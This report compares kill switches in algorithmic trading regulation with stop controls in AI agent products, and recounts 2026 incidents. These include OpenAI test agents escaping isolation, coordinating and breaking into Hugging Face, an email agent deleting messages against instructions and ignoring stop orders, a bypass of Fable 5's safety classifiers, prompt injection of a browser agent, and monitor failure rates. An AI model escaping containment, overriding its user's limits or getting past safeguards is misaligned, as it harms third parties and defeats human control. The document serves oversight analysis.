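A pre-trade limit is a form of containment. The other controls usually need someone to notice a problem first, although brokers also apply their own automatic limits.

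EU law requires the broker's controls to be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change the settings on its own controls. US brokers must likewise keep "direct and exclusive control" over their risk controls, according to a summary of SEC staff guidance published by Mondaq. A client under pressure to trade therefore cannot raise the broker's limit, and a bug in the client's software is unlikely to disable it.

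The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires an exchange to be able to cancel a member's open orders as a last resort. The exchange must be able to do this when the member asks because the member cannot delete the orders itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading.

As with AI agents, the firms that can halt a trading program know less about what it was supposed to do the further they are from its source. An exchange sees the orders sent to it but not the firm's total position across other exchanges. A client's broker may know the client's credit limit but not its strategy. Knight's case was worse because Knight was itself the broker, so no other broker stood between SMARS and the market.

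### What the EU means by a kill function

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty program.

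Firms asked whether they needed a single kill button for every market and client. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm may use a combination of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision can trigger the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them.

Cancelling open orders under Article 12 does not reverse completed trades, and would not by itself stop a program like Power Peg from sending more orders. Other articles fill some of these gaps by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading and to have a plan for managing the remaining orders and positions, which amounts to requiring a safe state.

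The provision that best fits Knight's failure limits repeated executions. After a set number of them, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

The regulation also covers the people and procedures on which the kill function depends:

- **Testing.** Firms must test algorithms away from live markets, and a person designated by senior management must approve each launch or substantial update. Before a launch, the firm sets limits on the value and number of orders. Every year it must also test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.
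- **Self-assessment.** The risk department writes an annual report on the firm's algorithms, controls and compliance. Internal audit checks the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must correct any deficiencies.
- **Staffing.** The firm needs enough people who understand its systems. Compliance staff must have access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does at all times. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.
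- **Monitoring.** Both the trader and an independent risk function must watch the trading as it happens, and alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

Knight Capital had none of the incident procedures that would have made a kill switch useful. The switch would have helped little if the firm's technicians still believed they had to find the bug before using it.

### The US futures regulator chose principles

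In December 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and other derivatives, proposed a detailed rule for trading firms called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. It revised the proposal the following year and later withdrew it. *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, by the law firm Davis Polk, explains that the rule would have required risk controls at several stages of a transaction. Firms that traded by algorithm with their own money would also have had to register, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020).

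The most contentious demand was that firms hand over the source code of their trading strategies without a subpoena. The JD Supra article *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* describes this and the registration requirement as the proposal's most serious flaws. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) also records objections that the rule was too prescriptive, would duplicate existing controls and would have costs that exceeded its benefits.

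The CFTC's commissioners voted 3–2 in June 2020 to withdraw the proposed Reg AT, according to the futures industry's trade association (*CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal*, 2020). In December they voted 4–1 to adopt a set of principles for exchanges (Jim Hamilton Blog, 2020). The principles require exchanges to make rules for their traders to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions, and to apply their own pre-trade controls.

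Exchanges know their own markets and can change their rules faster than a federal agency can. But the principles regulate exchanges, not trading firms, so they do little about a position that a firm builds across several exchanges. The objection to duplicate controls also looks weaker after Citigroup's error, when one control often caught what another had missed. Access to source code has little to do with halting a faulty program, and the CFTC made a rule about risk controls easier to oppose by including it.

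### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets, describes how the bank's systems handled the order.

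The trader checked the basket's value, but a price feed was unavailable and the system substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, close enough to the figure the trader expected. At 8:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without reading to the end of the list. A final confirmation box showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

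| What happened to the basket | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader created it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped orders at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended orders after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

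Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but Citigroup had not introduced it in London. The FCA concluded that it would have stopped the whole order. A hard block that compared each order with the stock's normal daily trading volume would also have done so. Citigroup applied that block to orders sent straight to an exchange but not to orders that went through its algorithms.

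Another control suspended trading in a stock if the price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived, but its threshold was too high. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders.

Human monitoring was even less effective. The team that normally watched these orders was away. The desk covering for it called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling, but did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of large UK firms, reports that a second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trading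 had stopped.

The trader noticed the error at 9:07, and cancelling the order then took several attempts over three and a half minutes. At the average pace of the selling, about $350 million of the shares would have been sold in that time. The algorithm's slow pace also helped, since it was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. If it had tried to sell everything at once, as a program built for speed might have, the trader would probably have noticed too late.

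In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024) describes the PRA's case as its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA treated the failures as more serious because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. It also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order from one system to the next.

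Citigroup added the missing hard blocks within eleven days of the error, so technical difficulty does not explain why London had lacked them for nine years. It set the new basket limit at $4 billion, the same as in New York. A mistaken $3 billion basket would still pass that limit, although Citigroup also cut the limit for each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.

### What supervisors have found since

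The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many blocked bad orders before they left the firm's servers. The weaknesses were mainly in oversight and testing. Some annual self-assessments left out parts of the regulation, some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for controls, and some compliance staff did not understand how the controls worked. Some firms also tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions.

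The FCA based its review on the firms' documents, a data request and meetings, so the review is better evidence that controls existed than that they would work in an emergency. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

ESMA and national regulators carried out a similar exercise in 2024, prompted by the sudden fall in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had pre-trade controls, but these were "not always robust". ESMA responded with its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which sets out what national regulators should expect of firms but is not binding.

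Several of ESMA's points would have applied directly to Knight or Citigroup. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. A trader should have to take a deliberate step to override a soft block, such as entering the order again. Firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, in case an algorithm gets stuck in a loop. They should test their controls before first use, after major changes and after any incident that suggests a control has failed. ESMA also says an IT department lacks the authority to act as the independent check on a trader.

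Firms that use another company's algorithm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. A right only to ask the supplier for help may be of little use if the supplier takes an hour to answer.

ESMA also expects firms to account for the risks of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, so a firm's duty to be able to stop such a program comes mainly from the trading rules.

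## Stop controls in AI agent products today

Most stop controls in today's AI agents are voluntary, because the laws that require a way to stop an AI system cover only some kinds of system. Few makers of AI agents have a duty comparable to the one in EU trading rules, under which a firm must be able to withdraw all its open orders with a single decision. The 2025 AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues is the fullest record of stop controls in agents.

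### What the makers of thirty agents documented

The index covers twelve chat assistants that can use tools, five browser agents and thirteen platforms on which businesses build their own agents. For each product, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, with a cut-off date of 31 December 2025. One field covered emergency stops and other shutdown controls. The researchers looked at some products' interfaces but did not test whether the controls worked. They invited the companies to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the thirty products.

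| Feature | Products that documented it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
| An isolated environment, such as a virtual machine | 9 |
| A mode for watching critical actions live | 5 |

Four products (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) could run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them. The paper does not describe whether or how the remaining six can be stopped. On some business platforms, the customer's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw an agent from use.

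A product may have a stop control that the documents do not mention. n8n, for example, has a workflow setting that cancels a run after a chosen time, which is a limited stop control. Alibaba and n8n also publish the code of their agent frameworks, so a capable developer could find out how to end a run. HubSpot and IBM do not publish theirs, so their customers depend more on what the companies choose to explain.

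A survey of documents can just as easily overstate how well stop controls work. The frameworks that Khan tested would have been marked "yes" in such a survey because they had pause and cancel controls, but some of those controls let actions through.

Stop buttons were about twice as common as isolation, possibly because a stop button is useful even when nothing dangerous is happening. V7 Labs' *Stop Button* (2026) announced the feature for the company's agent, whose research and coding tasks could take five to ten minutes. Users previously had to wait for a task to finish before trying again, and the company presented the button mainly as a way to work faster. Isolation takes engineering effort and restricts what an agent can do, and its benefit is mostly invisible until something goes wrong. Of the thirteen business platforms in the index, seven described safeguards that customers could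 set up but did not describe any isolation.

### Stopping four kinds of agent

ChatGPT Agent works on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts and whose command line has limited network access. It asks the user for approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Ending a run does not cancel scheduled runs.

The product also gives outsiders a way to stop it, because it digitally signs each request it sends to a website and the site can check the signature against a public key. A shop that receives absurd orders could therefore recognise the agent and refuse its requests without blocking human customers. No other product in the index signs its requests. Six products identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from home or local internet addresses, which makes them hard to distinguish from a person. A supplier may have no practical way to turn one of these agents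 away.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in a terminal on the user's machine. By default it can only read files, and it asks permission before editing them or running commands. It can write only in the folder where the user started it and in that folder's subfolders. The user can stop it at any time, but stopping a run does not by itself revoke the keys or passwords its tools use.

Users who tire of an agent's approval requests can turn on automatic approval. German metalworkers bypassed machine guards for similar reasons, sometimes because the machine had no safe alternative. Anthropic provides a safer alternative for Claude Code, an isolated environment with limited file and network access where it can run commands with fewer interruptions. Users have to enable it, but it gives them less reason to bypass approval requests and reduces the damage an unwatched agent can do.

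Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, gave users much less control at the end of 2025. It carried out requests without approval steps, and users could not easily intervene until it had finished. Perplexity documented no isolation for the agent. Security researchers had also shown that text on a malicious web page could act as a command to Comet, a technique known as prompt injection, so a user might have needed to stop the agent while it was following an attacker's instructions.

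On business platforms, customers decide how much control to keep over agents. HubSpot Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can turn this requirement off for agents that start automatically. According to the AI Agent Index's *Agent Builder* entry, users of OpenAI's Agent Builder can pause or stop an agent at any time, but the agent needs human approval only if someone adds that component to the workflow. HubSpot cannot foresee every use of its agents, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model, so neither is well placed to judge which actions need a check.

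A newer product lets companies avoid stopping everything at once. MuleSoft, a Salesforce business that connects companies' software, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. It then blocks the credentials the agent needs (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Blocking credentials is the right approach because it does not rely on the agent's cooperation. But MuleSoft can block only the credentials it controls, so an agent that has a password from somewhere else, or a token that another service will accept for an hour, could presumably keep working for a while.

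### The agent that kept deleting email

The best-known failure to stop a deployed agent occurred in February 2026 and involved Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can manage email and calendars. OpenClaw had become popular only weeks earlier. According to Willison (2026), its creator, Peter Steinberger, had just announced that he was joining OpenAI and planned to transfer the project to an independent foundation.

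The known details come from Yue's own posts, which included screenshots of the conversation with the agent, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Two news reports agree on the outline of the event but differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that OpenClaw deleted Yue's entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that it deleted hundreds of emails.

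Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her real inbox, but to do nothing until she told it to. The real inbox was much larger. An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agent software shortens the older parts of a long conversation, a process called compaction. By Yue's account, the agent lost the instruction to ask first and began deleting emails.

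Yue used her phone to order her OpenClaw agent to stop, twice and in different words, according to Tom's Hardware. The deletions continued, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting OpenClaw and end its processes there. Yue had the right to stop her agent but lacked a reliable way to do it remotely. Her case fits Perez's analysis of AI incidents, which found that when someone could have stopped an agentic system but nobody did, the missing element was mostly technical.

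The approval step failed because it was only a sentence in the conversation. If OpenClaw had been given permission to read messages but not delete them, the email service would have enforced that limit and compaction could not have removed it. Yue's test was also too small to reveal the problem. She tested on less mail than the agent would have to handle, which she called a "rookie mistake", whereas trading firms in the EU have to test their systems above peak volumes.

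The stop failed for a different reason. OpenClaw receives orders to stop through the same chat as every other message, so the software has to distinguish commands to halt the run from instructions for the model. Release 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's posts, added many more phrases that count as a command to halt, including "please stop", "do not do that" and "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks (OpenClaw, 2026). The release notes do not mention Yue, but the timing suggests a connection.

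OpenClaw's current help page, *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, lists twenty English phrases that halt a run. The message must contain nothing else, so "stop, you're deleting my email" would not count. By default, OpenClaw passes a message like that to the model as guidance at the next model call. If the program is partway through deleting a batch of messages, the model does not receive the guidance until the deletion finishes. A user can change this setting so that any new message aborts the run, but has to do so before an emergency for it to help.

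Halting the run may also leave background processes going. To end one, the user has to ask the agent to run a separate command that names the process. This is a poor design for an emergency because it depends on the cooperation of the agent that the user is trying to stop. Restarting the computer may not end the work either, because a September version of OpenClaw resumes eligible interrupted tasks after a restart, according to its *Release notes* (2026). That is convenient after a power cut, but the standard for industrial machines requires a stopped machine to stay still until a person deliberately starts it again.

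OpenClaw's users can stop it by hand when they are watching, but much of the appeal of such agents is that they work unattended. One enthusiast quoted by Goldman described waking up to eight hours of finished work. In the same article, Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, warned that a system with 95% accuracy on each step becomes chaotic over twenty steps. If the errors are independent, it would complete all twenty without a mistake only 36% of the time. For an agent that runs overnight, an automatic limit on deletions would be more useful than a longer list of stop phrases.

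### What customers and insurers ask for

Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already want terms resembling a kill switch in their contracts with AI vendors. Large companies do not always know when a vendor has turned on AI functions in software they already use. They also cannot shut down a system that runs on someone else's servers, so they need the vendor to give them a way to intervene.

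This is one lawyer's account of the market, and it does not show how many vendors agree to such terms. Bhargava adds that a customer who obtains the control must still decide when to use it and whether to slow the system down or shut it off. Knight Capital could halt its router but had not made these decisions in advance.

Some indirect evidence suggests that corporate buyers can change what vendors do. Five of the thirty products in the index had no documented compliance with an established standard, such as one for information security, while ten had no documented AI safety framework. Corporate buyers often ask for security certificates, which may explain the difference. If they asked as routinely for proof that a stop control works, vendors would probably supply it. OpenClaw's users had no such leverage because the software is free and they had no supply contract to negotiate.

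Insurers could also make cover depend on a working stop control, but so far they have more visibly moved to limit their own exposure. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has written optional wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. It came into use in January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the insured firm, so the firm has a reason to prevent it. But the exclusion applies whether or not the firm has a good stop control, so the firm gets no better cover for having one.

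### Standards that name the feature but do not test it

Security standards have started to mention stop controls for agents. The Secure Controls Framework, a catalogue of security measures that organisations can adopt voluntarily, includes an "Agent Kill Switch / User Control". As reproduced on myctrl.tools' *AAT-29.13—Agent Kill Switch / User Control*, it calls for mechanisms that let authorised users or operators immediately halt or disable an agent in case of unexpected behaviour or harm.

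The description sets no test for "immediately" and does not mention background tasks, credentials or restarts. A vendor could reasonably claim to meet it with a button that ends only the run shown on the screen. By comparison, the machinery standard's rules on triggering and resetting an emergency stop are specific enough for an engineer to check on a finished product.

Government guidance is similarly general. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate systems that perform in unintended ways. Perez counts it among the instruments that mention interruption without settling who may stop a system, when, or what a safe state is. NIST began work on agents in early 2026 by asking industry how to secure them. Singapore's 2026 framework is more specific about containment, recommending limits on an agent's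 tools and data, and checkpoints where a person must approve an action. Both frameworks are voluntary, so their effect will depend largely on whether customers and insurers require companies to follow them.

### What AI companies have promised

In the best-known American pledge, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, starting in 2023, on matters such as outside testing, labelling AI-generated content and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The commitments don't include providing a way to halt a running system.

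Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. As with the agent index, a company may have scored low because it didn't disclose a practice it follows. Protecting weights matters for shutdown because anyone who steals them can run the model on other servers, where its developer can't switch it off.

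The carmakers' braking pledge produced better results than the White House commitments, and it was much easier to check because it had a deadline, a numerical target and published progress reports. An AI company could promise, for example, that by a certain date its stop control would end scheduled tasks and sub-agents in 95% of test runs. The White House commitments contained nothing that measurable.

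Companies also publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test dangerous capabilities and what safeguards they will apply. Half of the products in the index referred to one. The frameworks mainly cover decisions about development and release, but some also cover models already in use. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in mid-2025, Anthropic promised that if a model turned out to need stronger safeguards and temporary measures were not enough, it would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one.

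That promise covers only the model, so an agent built on it might not stop. The furniture maker's program could keep sending requests to the weaker replacement, which might make more mistakes with the hinges. The policy also left the decision to Anthropic, but the company withdrew two models in June 2026 in response to a US government order.

### Automatic stops inside AI companies

After agents it was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule for halting agents. According to Axios, an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within thirty minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without human involvement.

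The strength of this rule is that OpenAI's staff, unlike Knight Capital's technicians, would have to pause the agent even if they did not yet understand the fault. Thirty minutes is still a long time for software. At its average rate during the 2012 failure, Knight's router would have made about 2.7 million trades in that time. The right limit depends on what the agent can do, and an agent that can move money or delete data may need an immediate automatic pause.

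An automatic stop also depends on the monitor detecting the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on forty simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, twelve only some of the time, and twenty never, so its overall success rate was between 23% and 47%. Anthropic designed the attacks for this test, so the figures do not show how often the monitor would miss ordinary misbehaviour. The research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

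OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made this claim after it knew what to look for. The false alarm rate also matters, because staff who have to pause useful work every few hours will be tempted to raise the threshold, as Citigroup did with its price control.

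## Two AI shutdowns in 2026 and the wider incident record

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off some users of two AI models. Anthropic, which could stop the models immediately but not selectively, switched them off for everyone. A month later, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers but could not stop them at their source.

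### An order covering foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Perez explains that it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers (automatic filters) that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government. Anyone who got past Fable's filters might therefore be able to use abilities that Anthropic had meant for that group.

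Three days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for all customers "to ensure compliance" and left its other models running. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

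Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. Blocking by location would not have been enough, since the order covered a Canadian in Chicago but not an American in Paris. Sorting users would have been even harder for business customers, whose software usually reaches a model through a company account. The provider may not know which employee made a request, and a scheduled agent may send requests when nobody is using it.

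EU trading firms must be able to trace each trading order to its source, but Anthropic evidently had no comparable record of its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality. Such checks would have allowed a narrower shutdown in June, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect proof of citizenship from them to prepare for a shutdown order that might never come.

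### The dispute over the bypass

The government has not published the directive, so most public information about its reasons comes from Anthropic. Officials cited a demonstrated way around Fable's safeguards but gave no specific national security finding. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass.

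Anthropic also argued that recalling every model with one narrow bypass would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no provider can currently make its safeguards perfect. That is a fair objection to the standard. But a government that had just learned of one bypass could not know how many others existed, and waiting for someone to do harm with it would have defeated the purpose of acting early. Outsiders cannot judge who was right about the danger without the government's evidence.

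Restricting access by nationality was a poor safeguard, since an American could have used the same bypass. Export controls restrict what foreigners can obtain, so officials presumably wrote the directive to fit a power they already had. President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI a week earlier, but according to Perez it did not settle who may order a deployed model halted, and it supplied no legal basis for the directive. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

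The government did not issue a comparable order to OpenAI, but the company delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The government's leverage came from voluntary agreements.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Users, including Americans whom the order did not cover, lost Fable 5 for up to nineteen days. A cybersecurity concern prompted the order, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from people who find and fix security flaws.

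Anthropic described the withdrawal as abrupt and announced no period for finishing work in progress. An agent built on Fable could have lost its model halfway through a job. Customers could switch to another Claude model, but a careful customer would first have tested whether the agent still behaved properly with the new model.

Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated it. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July. Perez observes that current provisions on stopping AI almost entirely neglect the return to service, so no statute defined what would count as safe enough. The condition the two sides arrived at was narrow, since the classifier dealt with one bypass and Anthropic had said from the start that people would probably find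 others.

### Who stopped the agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated anyway and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

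| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
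| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source |
| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI could have ended the test two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, its staff traced the suspicious activity to the test and saw that the agents were communicating. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not understand how significant that communication was. They fixed the security flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed two days later. Staff at Knight Capital had also concentrated on repairing a fault before they understood what the software was doing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

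Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It closed the flaws the agents had used, removed the agents from its systems, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports, from the company's later analysis, that the agents had been inside for about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place largely over a weekend, so the change suggests that the company responded more slowly than it wanted.

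In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had "detected and stopped the activity". Hugging Face did remove the intruders, but its defences may not fully explain why the attack subsided. According to METR's reconstruction, many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and the attack wound down afterwards.

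Hugging Face's response was also limited to its own systems. Agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face could not have stopped them there, and at that point it did not know whose agents they were.

### Four days to find the source

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement and the public. It had first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the attack code it submitted, so it used a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

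The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network and had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

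OpenAI identified the source four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and nine days after the break-in began. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the delay as a week from the event itself. In July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to its August account, the team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network, but connecting it to Hugging Face required information from both companies.

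A complete shutdown took longer. On 20 July OpenAI blocked the test from running anywhere and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported that all work by the main model's family was shut down, but OpenAI later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now developing a tool to halt tests by type of work, agent or task. It also plans to specify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it.

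Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its report to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Members of the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act before the end of July.

### How often anything stops a harmful AI system

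Both cases came too late to be included in Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI. The study used a May 2026 snapshot of 1,480 incidents. Perez set aside 80 to develop the coding questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the other 1,400 independently. Excluding 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

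In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The study did not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots off patrol within days, but the study records no stop for the incident.

Something did interrupt the system in the other 241 incidents:

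| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, usually by the developer or operator | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

The first group includes Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of the bot producing racist messages. The second includes the US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. Technical cut-offs, which are closest to a kill switch in the usual sense, account for only 13% of the stops.

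Perez also asked whether someone could have stopped the systems that kept running. According to the coding, a stop was possible in principle in all 972 incidents. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it, and OpenAI's decision on 27 June would probably belong in this group. In another 506, the legal or institutional authority to use or compel a stop was missing, and in the remaining 126, the technology was missing.

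COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, is an example of missing authority. American courts used it for years despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias. A court could have stopped using the scores without any new technology, but no institution was responsible for reviewing and suspending the software.

The balance changes with the system's autonomy:

| Kind of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
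|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

The overall total is therefore weak evidence about agents, because 85% of its cases involve systems that are not agentic. Even the last row mostly covers physical machines, because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic. The 30 technical gaps involve fifteen vehicles, eight robots, six software agents and one other system. Six cases are too few to establish what software agents usually lack, but they are consistent with Yue's failure to stop OpenClaw by phone and Khan's tests of agent frameworks, which are better evidence about current products.

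Agentic systems were also interrupted more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for the rest. Perez could not tell whether this was because institutions are more wary of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous. Systems resisted a stop in only two incidents. One was a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

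### How reliable the coding is

The two models gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On feasibility, chance alone would have produced about 41% agreement, so 60% is a modest improvement.

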